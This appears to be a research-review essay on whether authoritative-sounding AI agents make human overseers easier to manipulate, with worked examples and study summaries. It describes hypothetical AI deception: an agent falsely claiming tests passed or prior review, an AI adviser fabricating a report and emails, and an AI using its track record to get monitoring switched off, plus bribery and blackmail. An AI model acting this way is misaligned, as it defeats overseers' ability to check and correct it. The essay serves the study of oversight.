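# Do persuasive, authoritative-sounding AI agents make their human overseers easier to manipulate?

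## What do authority, trust and manipulation mean here?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Regulators and companies increasingly treat it as a critical safeguard, sometimes as the last one. Overseers often cannot verify the system's output directly, so they judge it partly by how competent it sounds. This raises the question of whether a more convincing system wins more misplaced trust and can therefore manipulate its overseers more easily. The terms need careful definition because psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists do not all use "trust" and "manipulation" in the same sense.

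Suppose an engineer at a payments company is reviewing an AI agent's proposed change to the code that retries failed payments. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, with limited supervision. The change touches nine files. The agent has included a clearly written page of justification, with two links to the database's documentation, a reference to an outage last spring, and a line reporting that every test passed. The release closes in ten minutes, so the engineer has time to read either the justification or the code carefully, but not both.

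The engineer is the overseer, the person who decides whether to accept, correct or stop what the system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates this role from that of the user. For example, clinicians who read head scans with an AI tool are users, while a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is an overseer. In software, one person may well hold both roles, since the engineer may also have asked for the change.

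*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up an account on which a useful overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, access to what the system is doing, self-control, and the right intentions. The law mostly deals with power. For AI systems in high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. (These duties start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.) Our engineer has that power, in the form of a reject button, but lacks access, because ten minutes is too little time to read nine files, and so relies on the page of justification instead.

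Apparent authority is how competent and trustworthy a system seems from its wording, citations, tone and fluency, whether or not it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "expert mimicry" for much the same thing: citations, structured answers, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. An answer with these features may be correct. A person or an AI can change the tone without changing the content, so experimenters can test the effect of tone alone.

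### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's much older review of how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An engineer who distrusts the agent may approve the change anyway because time has run out, and one who trusts it completely may still hold the change back because company rules require a second reviewer.

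A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence about oversight. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue for measuring what people do with each piece of advice, right or wrong, separately from how they feel about the system. People also accept advice despite reservations about its source, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier work, and they examine the reasoning less closely when they already agree with the conclusion. Trust still matters to the engineer's case because, according to Lee and See, it takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

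Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes in it, perhaps despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both problems are older than language models. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who refused automatic controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad, so an engineer who approves everything from a very accurate agent isn't relying on it appropriately, even though most of the approvals will be correct.

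Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they find the Act's short definition too simple for a phenomenon with technical, psychological and social causes. Automation bias explains only some overreliance. If the engineer approves a faulty change after dismissing a failed test, that looks like automation bias. The engineer would still have overrelied if there had been no sign of a fault in those ten minutes, but there would have been no contrary evidence to discount.

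### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. Rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the other person thinks them over. A manipulator tries to prevent that thinking or distort it with bad information.

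Suppose the agent's page includes a log entry showing that a customer was charged twice, and explains how the new code prevents this. The engineer can check the log. Now suppose the agent instead falsely claims that two senior colleagues have already reviewed the change. This may be more persuasive, but it is a problem because it gives the engineer a reason to stop checking.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The accounts collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mostly treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and every version runs into awkward cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging does not count. If any non-rational influence counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview, which seems too strict. Polished prose can give an impression of authority that goes beyond the evidence,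 much as a good suit does at an interview, and few people would call the suit manipulative. Polish alone, unlike a fabricated citation, should not count as manipulation in an AI system either.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The false remark about senior colleagues does process harm even if the engineer ignores it or the change turns out to be good.

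### Convincing errors and deliberate falsehoods

The payments change could be wrong in at least two ways. The agent may have read documentation for an older version of the database and confidently written on its page that the retry is safe when it is not. Or a test may have failed, and the agent may have written that every test passed even though its own records show the failure. The two pages would look alike to the engineer, who has only ten minutes.

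Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases in *The MASK Benchmark*. An inaccurate system has a false belief. A lying system makes a statement that contradicts its belief, intending someone to accept it. Whether a language model (the text-generating system behind most agents) has beliefs is open to dispute, so they substitute the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They ask about a fact neutrally, then ask again in a situation that rewards a false answer. If the answers differ, the second counts as a lie, even if it happens to be true. Better knowledge would fix the mistake about the database, but it would not stop an agent from hiding the test result.

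A harder case, between an honest mistake and a lie, comes from training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that read well, this process can reward a model for writing them, even if nobody intends that. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misleading output that developers did not intend from the output of models that researchers deliberately train or instruct to mislead.

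*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four features for judging whether a system is manipulating people: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, and RLHF can create that incentive. On this account, a system has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Intent is much harder to show than incentive, because the evidence for it may lie in the model's internal workings, which researchers cannot easily read.

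Some definitions of manipulation don't require a plan to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Klenk's view that a manipulator influences people negligently, without caring whether the method gives them real reasons. A model trained to win approval fits that description rather well, if a machine can be negligent at all. It is more cautious to call such a model misleading, and to say it manipulates on purpose only when there is evidence that it adapts what it writes to get around the overseer. Honest errors are still relevant to manipulation, since an engineer who approves a mistaken change because the page reads well would probably approve a dishonest page that reads equally well. This inference is limited, because a system that deceives on purpose can also adjust to the overseer's checks.

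### Counting an overseer's mistakes

In most experiments in this field, a person acts as a judge and an AI as an adviser. In one version, called consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. In another, called debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. In both, the researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge chooses it.

The most useful measure for oversight is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer approves as correct. If the engineer reviews 100 changes over a month and 20 of them are faulty, the false positive rate is the share of those 20 that the engineer approves.

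| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The false positive rate is the share of faulty changes that were approved, which is 9 out of 20, or 45%. This differs from the share of approved changes that are faulty, which is 9 out of 81, or about 11%. The eight sound changes in the rejected column are cases of underreliance.

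The false positive rate can also move in the opposite direction from the damage. Suppose a better agent makes only 10 faulty changes in 100, and the engineer, finding them harder to spot, approves 6. The false positive rate has risen to 60%, while the number of faulty changes that reach customers has fallen from 9 to 6. The rate matters more to someone worried about manipulation, because their concern is the rare, well-disguised fault rather than the average one.

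Wen and colleagues measured this rate in conditions close to the engineer's. Their programming evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests and run the code.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. The table shows three systems that each give 100 answers, all with 80% confidence.

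| System | Right | Wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | calibrated |
| B | 60 | 40 | overconfident |
| C | 95 | 5 | underconfident |

System A reports its error rate accurately but doesn't show the engineer which 20 answers are wrong. To do that, its confidence would have to be high on the right answers and low on the wrong ones. Lee and See also use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. An overseer may ignore the confidence a system states, even when it is accurate.

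### Breaking the question into parts

No single experiment can show whether authoritative AI agents make their overseers easier to manipulate, but evidence can address parts of the question. Measuring how often people accept wrong AI output requires known errors and a count of approvals. A fair test of whether style makes them accept more holds the content fixed and changes only how expert it sounds. Otherwise, the answers that sound more expert may also be better.

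Overseers should differ from ordinary users, since organisations usually pick them for expertise or train them to spot failures. But 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so much of what researchers know about reliance on AI comes from people who have never done the engineer's job. Stated uncertainty might help overseers. If the agent had said it was 60% confident that the retry was safe, the engineer might have opened the code first. That would help only if the 60% reflected how often such claims are right and the engineer acted on it.

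## Why might a more convincing AI be harder to oversee?

Because the engineer has to rely on the agent's page of justification, a lot depends on what makes such a page look trustworthy. The argument that a more convincing AI is harder to oversee goes like this:

1. Overseers cannot check everything, so they use cues to decide what to approve and what to look into.
2. Among people, fluency, detail and confidence partly track competence, which makes them reasonable cues.
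3. An AI system can produce these cues whether or not it is right.
4. Overseers therefore approve wrong outputs more often when the outputs carry these cues.
5. A system whose goal depends on an overseer accepting a falsehood can exploit this.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and each could be false for some overseers or some kinds of work. The claim that overseers approve more wrong outputs most needs its own evidence. It doesn't follow from the earlier premises, because overseers might notice that polish no longer indicates correctness and ignore it. Premise 5 describes what a system with such a goal could do, without claiming that any system has one. Even without such a goal, training that rewards human approval might fill wrong outputs with these cues.

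The least controversial part of the argument is that overseers don't have time to check everything. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, points out that people who check everything an AI gives them redo the work it was meant to save. So they need some basis for choosing what to check.

### Why the cues work among people

People who know more tend to speak more confidently, and listeners who want the same outcome often do well to defer to them. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested it by asking pairs of students to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite portrait that the other couldn't see, one a good likeness and the other nearly useless. In a pilot study, people working alone picked the right face 73% of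 the time with a good portrait and 7% with a poor one, and those with a good portrait were much more confident. When the pairs conferred, the better-informed partner's confidence tended to win the other over. A later experiment with geometric shapes found similar effects face to face and over instant messaging. This suggests that people convey confidence mostly through their words, so a language model could convey it too.

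The heuristic only makes sense when the two people want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years. No sensible customer would believe the dealer on confidence alone. An overseer normally treats an agent as a colleague rather than a dealer, and can't tell from the agent's tone whether this is a mistake.

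Detail is also informative, although more about honesty than competence. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies in which people judged true and false accounts. People who looked only at how detailed an account was could tell the two apart, while those who went by intuition did no better than chance. In live interviews, judging by detail alone correctly classified 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the lies.

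A cue such as good writing helps an overseer judge reports to the extent that it appears more often in sound reports than in faulty ones. Suppose 90% of sound reports are well written and only 30% of faulty ones are. Good writing then triples the odds that a report is sound. If an AI writes 95% of both kinds well, good writing doesn't change those odds.

### When the cues become cheap

Good writing used to take effort, and people who understood their subject found it easier. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "fluency trap" for what happens if machines can produce such writing with almost no effort and readers keep trusting it as much as before.

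There is good evidence that cues such as complex prose are losing their value as signs of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Among recent papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to do so. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The method for detecting AI text was imperfect, and the study can't show that AI caused the reversal.

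Job applications have changed in a similar way. In April 2023 the site Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured how closely each letter matched the job advertisement. After the launch, the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in that market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

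It is less clear that people keep being fooled. The referees gave complex AI-assisted papers lower marks, which suggests the fancy prose hadn't fooled them. The employers gave tailored letters less weight within a month, and the experienced ones adjusted most. So the cues can become useless without overseers approving more bad work.

But referees can read the work itself, and experienced employers know the pool of applicants. An overseer who can't judge the content has less other information to rely on. In two experiments, *Own and others' confidence in social information use* found that other people's confidence swayed participants most when the participants' own confidence was low, even though they didn't know how accurate the others were. An engineer with nine unread files similarly has little basis for confidence in their own judgment.

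Kubsch suggests that readers automatically compare a claim with what they already know, but check it carefully only when their doubt passes some threshold, and that a confident answer can keep their doubt below it. Suppose a student asks why a ball bounces lower each time, and the AI replies that gravity does negative work on the way up and so dissipates the ball's energy. This is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down. The student may sense that something is off and still accept the answer because of its technical terms. Kubsch's account is a theory, and he says that this kind of vigilance remains untested as a measured disposition, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

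Overseers who learn to discount convincing writing have a different problem, which is that they may lose the use of honest arguments too. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may still not be reliably truthful. The main harm it identifies is what philosophers call undercutting defeat. For example, someone who sees a red wall loses their reason to think it is red when they learn that a red lamp is shining on it, though the wall may still be red. Similarly, if a system could argue convincingly for anything, a convincing argument from it would no longer be much evidence. The engineer would then be unable to rely on a page of justification even when it was honest. The paper also warns of more motivated reasoning, presumably because people will find it easier to get a good argument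 for what they already want to believe.

### Borrowed and earned authority

As employers on Freelancer.com relied less on tailored letters, they relied more on reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs on the site. The correlation between these scores and employers' replies rose by 22%. In effect, employers moved from borrowed authority, which comes from style, to earned authority, which comes from a record of being right.

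Authority earned by being right is usually a better guide than an authoritative tone, because a track record is harder to fake. It can still mislead when people extend it to questions unlike those on which the system earned it. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a hypothetical AI assistant that is reliably correct about everyday matters where its user knows the truth. The user then starts to prefer its advice to that of friends on questions where the user doesn't know the truth, and lets it filter their news. The user has no record of the assistant's accuracy on those questions and only expects it to keep being right.

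The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that persuades mainly through authority it has earned by being right. It asks the reader to imagine a politician whose AI adviser falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI has also made many other surprising claims that were correct. A think tank report and many emails seem to support the accusation, but the AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI offers only weak counterarguments.

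The false claim needn't be especially well written. The politician believes it because ignoring this source has gone badly before, and because the AI controls much of what they read. This deliberately pessimistic thought experiment assumes an AI that outperforms people at every remote job, is trying to deceive them, and faces no countermeasures.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes a similar threat inside an AI company. In a manipulation attack, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, tries to sway employees towards decisions that serve that goal and harm the employees or the company. In one scenario, an AI working on safety research earns credibility through useful contributions and then asks for wider access to the company's systems. When the researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring,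 it cites its track record as proof of good faith. The paper also includes bribery and blackmail, which don't require the AI to seem authoritative, so the argument about convincing AI applies to only some of the attacks it describes.

Rewriting an answer in a plainer style removes only the authority it borrows from its style. Removing the authority the system has earned through its record would mean hiding that record from overseers, who have good reason to use it.

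### A thousand reports

An overseer can miss a larger share of a more accurate agent's faults even when fewer faults get through in total, as in the payments example. The higher miss rate makes deliberate deception easier. Here is an invented example in which two agents each write 1,000 reports.

| | Plain agent | Authoritative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 50 | 20 |
| Share of faults the overseer misses | 40% | 80% |
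| Faults that pass | 20 | 16 |
| Chance that one deliberate falsehood passes | 40% | 80% |

If either agent includes one deliberate falsehood and the overseer treats it like any other fault, the falsehood is twice as likely to get past the overseer when it comes from the authoritative agent. A falsehood designed to escape notice could be even more likely to get through.

Which agent is better depends on how much harm the falsehood would do. The authoritative agent results in four fewer ordinary faults per thousand reports but adds 40 percentage points to the chance that the falsehood passes. If each agent tells one deliberate falsehood per thousand reports, the plain agent is better once that falsehood does more harm than ten ordinary faults, because 40% of ten is four. If there is only a 1% chance of such a falsehood in a thousand reports, it would have to do more harm than a thousand ordinary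 faults. An organisation that uses agents to draft meeting notes should probably choose the authoritative one, but the choice is much harder if the reports are used to decide who gets access to critical systems.

The example also shows how borrowed authority can inflate earned authority. An overseer who never finds out about the missed faults counts them as successes, and so sees 30 faults from the plain agent and 4 from the authoritative one. The authoritative agent seems to make 7.5 times fewer errors than the plain agent, when it actually makes 2.5 times fewer.

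### Less discerning or more lenient?

An overseer who used to miss 40% of faults and now misses 80% may have become worse at telling good reports from bad, or may tell them apart as well as before but demand more evidence before rejecting one. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these two changes separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how different faulty and sound reports look to the overseer. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of a fault the overseer needs before rejecting a report, so a higher c means a more lenient overseer.

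Both come from two rates. H is the share of faulty reports that the overseer rejects, and F is the share of sound reports that the overseer also rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

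The example gives H, which is 60% for the plain agent and 20% for the authoritative one, but not F. Suppose the overseer rejects 10% of the plain agent's sound reports. Two of the many possibilities for the authoritative agent are these:

| | Faults caught | Sound reports rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Authoritative agent, overseer more lenient | 4 of 20 | about 9 of 980 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
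| Authoritative agent, overseer less discerning | 4 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 0.44 | 1.06 |

The lenient overseer has almost stopped rejecting anything, good or bad, but can still tell the difference. The less discerning overseer rejects sound reports as often as before and misses the faults because they now look like sound work. (The value of c rises here too, because the formula measures the overseer's threshold from the midpoint between the two kinds of report, and that midpoint has moved.)

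The two overseers need different remedies. A manager can tell the lenient overseer to be stricter, and that overseer could go back to catching 60% of faults while rejecting 10% of sound reports. The same instruction would work badly for the less discerning overseer, who would have to reject about 43% of sound reports to catch 60% of faults. That overseer needs better information, such as the raw test results, or more time with the code.

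An experiment that reports only how many errors people missed can't distinguish these cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly argues that testing people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, so a test should also include true but surprising statements and count how many of those they wrongly change.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a recommendation from an AI changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient. That threshold stayed about where it was without AI when the system helped people weigh a hypothesis instead of giving them a conclusion.

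A more thorough-looking account can also make an overseer more suspicious rather than more gullible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The models saw accounts of how the assistant had reached its choice, ranging from none at all to a long one. In the faulty cases, the long account falsely claimed that the assistant had checked the requirement the restaurant failed. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average whatever the account, but they rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more elaborate. The most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the two most advanced models barely changed. Because the overseers were machines and always had a customer review that exposed the error, we can learn little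 from this result about people facing hidden faults.

### Isn't it rational to defer to an accurate source?

Faults are rarer in the authoritative agent's reports, so a suspicious-looking passage is more likely to be a false alarm. An overseer is therefore largely justified in requiring stronger evidence before flagging one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) includes the standard method for finding the best threshold for flagging, which depends on how common faults are, how well the overseer can detect them, and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

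By this method, much of the overseer's leniency in the example is justified. The plain agent writes 19 sound reports for every faulty one, and the authoritative agent writes 49. The overseer's threshold for the plain agent is ideal if missing a fault is about nine times as bad as rejecting a sound report. With that same weighting and the same ability to tell faulty reports from sound ones, the ideal overseer of the authoritative agent would miss about 64% of faults. So more than half of the rise in missed faults from 40% to 80% could be sensible, and the rest would be overreliance.

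The overseer is still vulnerable, because a deliberate falsehood would get past even the ideal overseer 64% of the time. The calculation assumes that faults occur at random, at a known rate, and do a typical amount of harm. A system that is trying to deceive can choose when to do it, and would presumably do so when the stakes are high. Its average accuracy is then a poor guide to whether a high-stakes report is true.

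The method suggests using different thresholds for different decisions, which is a partial answer. If missing a fault were a hundred times as bad as a needless rejection, the same overseer should use a threshold that catches about 89% of the authoritative agent's faults but also rejects 38% of its sound reports. Rejecting that many sound reports would be absurd for routine work but might be reasonable when an agent asks for wider access or less monitoring. This only works for decisions that the overseer recognises as important, and the politician's AI adviser succeeds partly because nothing marks its false claim as unusual.

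### Didn't people evolve to resist persuasion?

Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, and *Risks from AI persuasion* infers from this that there shouldn't be many easy ways to manipulate people. It notes that political canvassing has small effects at best, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The evolutionary argument is a fair reason to doubt stories in which a few clever sentences take over someone's mind, but how well AI systems persuade people in conversation is a separate question for experiments to answer.

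The essay limits this argument to short interactions with sources people don't trust. An overseer may work with the same agent every day for a year and may have good reasons to trust it. Overseers also have less reason to resist persuasion, because few engineers have strong feelings about how software retries a failed payment, while a voter's party can be part of their identity.

Kubsch replies to the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers, who damage their reputations if they sound confident and turn out to be wrong, but argues that training a model towards what readers prefer produces the same confident manner without that accountability. People's defences still work, but they rely on signals that no longer indicate what they used to. I think this is a little too strong when applied to oversight, because AI companies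 have reputations to lose and an organisation can keep records of what each agent got wrong. The argument fits a single unexplained answer in a chat window better.

How well people resist persuasion may also depend on whether they are on guard. de Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. This should help overseers, who always know they are dealing with an AI. But the language models in the study still swayed participants and audiences, despite failing to show an understanding of how the arguments fitted together.

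### Don't decision makers already cope with biased advisers?

In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader compares AI systems to human technical advisers. Advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. They are influential, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this hasn't destroyed any democracies. The reader expects much the same from AI, as long as decision makers can still follow the issues and don't have to defer on nearly everything.

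The post's reply is that human advisers have been limited in ways that AI may not be. Each reaches only a few decision makers, who still judge mostly for themselves whether the advice is true and what the adviser stands to gain. A strong AI could advise many decision makers at once, and would also summarise the documents and conversations they might use to check its advice. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown but has a related concern that it may help a few powerful actors dominate.

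The comparison with human advisers is most reassuring when several advisers have different biases, because they tend to expose one another's mistakes. If one model writes the engineer's code, the page of justification and the second reviewer's summary, the engineer has only one adviser. Using a different model as well could help, although the post warns that the two might collude, or that the second might never get the chance to see the first one's lie.

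By the end of the exchange, the two had narrowed their disagreement. The author said that the AI might not need great persuasive skill, since most of its influence would come from its usefulness and its control over information. The reader agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AI systems more capable than the ones the reader had had in mind, but objected to calling this persuasion, because its cause is the AI's competence. I agree with the objection, and the distinction affects which remedies would work. Making an agent write more plainly would reduce the authority it gets from its style, but an overseer who defers because the agent has been right for a year would go on deferring.

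## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

People deferred to machines long before machines could write well. In the 1990s, psychologists put volunteers in simulated cockpits with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid gave no long justifications or citations, so the errors people made when using it give some idea of how much they defer to a machine even without persuasive writing.

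*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. Forty of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times, or about 65% of the time. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.

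Pilots of computerised airliners also made such errors when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in a similar way in a simulator. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some remembered seeing signals that they had expected but that had never appeared.

### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports much starker figures from five experiments with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose minor details that rarely appear in online text, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

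In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer to each question. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. Half the participants in Studies 2 to 4 also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The shares in the table are out of all six questions.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
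|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b | no | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Among all the unpaid participants, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they knew or could have reached.

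Study 2 also asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence of 29.6 closely matched their accuracy of 28%. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, against 5.3 for unpaid ones) and were more willing to overrule it. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Going by the averages in Study 3, a paid participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Payment raised people's willingness to say "I don't know" slightly, if at all, with or without AI. The researchers had expected AI to weaken this effect, but they found no sign of that in any of the three studies.

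### What always-wrong advice can show

When an AI is usually right, researchers struggle to tell whether people follow its advice out of blind deference or good judgement. Making the advice wrong almost every time solves this problem, because following it would rarely help.

The participants may not have been foolish to follow the AI. Under the payment rule, answering was better than declining whenever the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, so anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time had good reason to repeat its answer. That belief wasn't absurd, since the newer models the researchers tried, such as GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments measure how people react to wrong answers that come without warning, which is also the overseer's situation. They don't show that people would defer as much to a system they knew was unreliable.

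They also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because almost none of the advice was good. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested both kinds. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. (In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) The chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, and included a short rationale with both.

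In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a criterion (c) of about 1.14. These values mean that people were inclined to accept the chatbot's advice and were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

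However, the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the harm. But participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so the harm was probably about twice as large when they did consult it.

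In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a deadline made little difference to how often people followed bad advice, though it did make them worse at the puzzles. When they consulted the chatbot, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72% of the time, and people with no time limit did so 75% of the time. So more time might help the payments engineer less than one would expect, unless the engineer spends it on the code.

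### Does expertise protect people?

Film trivia is a poor guide to how professionals treat advice in their own field. The best evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known diagnoses and plant errors in the AI's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

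Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

This trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The misled physicians may have done no worse than they would have done alone. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made diagnoses in a simulation. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without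 AI.

Experience offers some protection against following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

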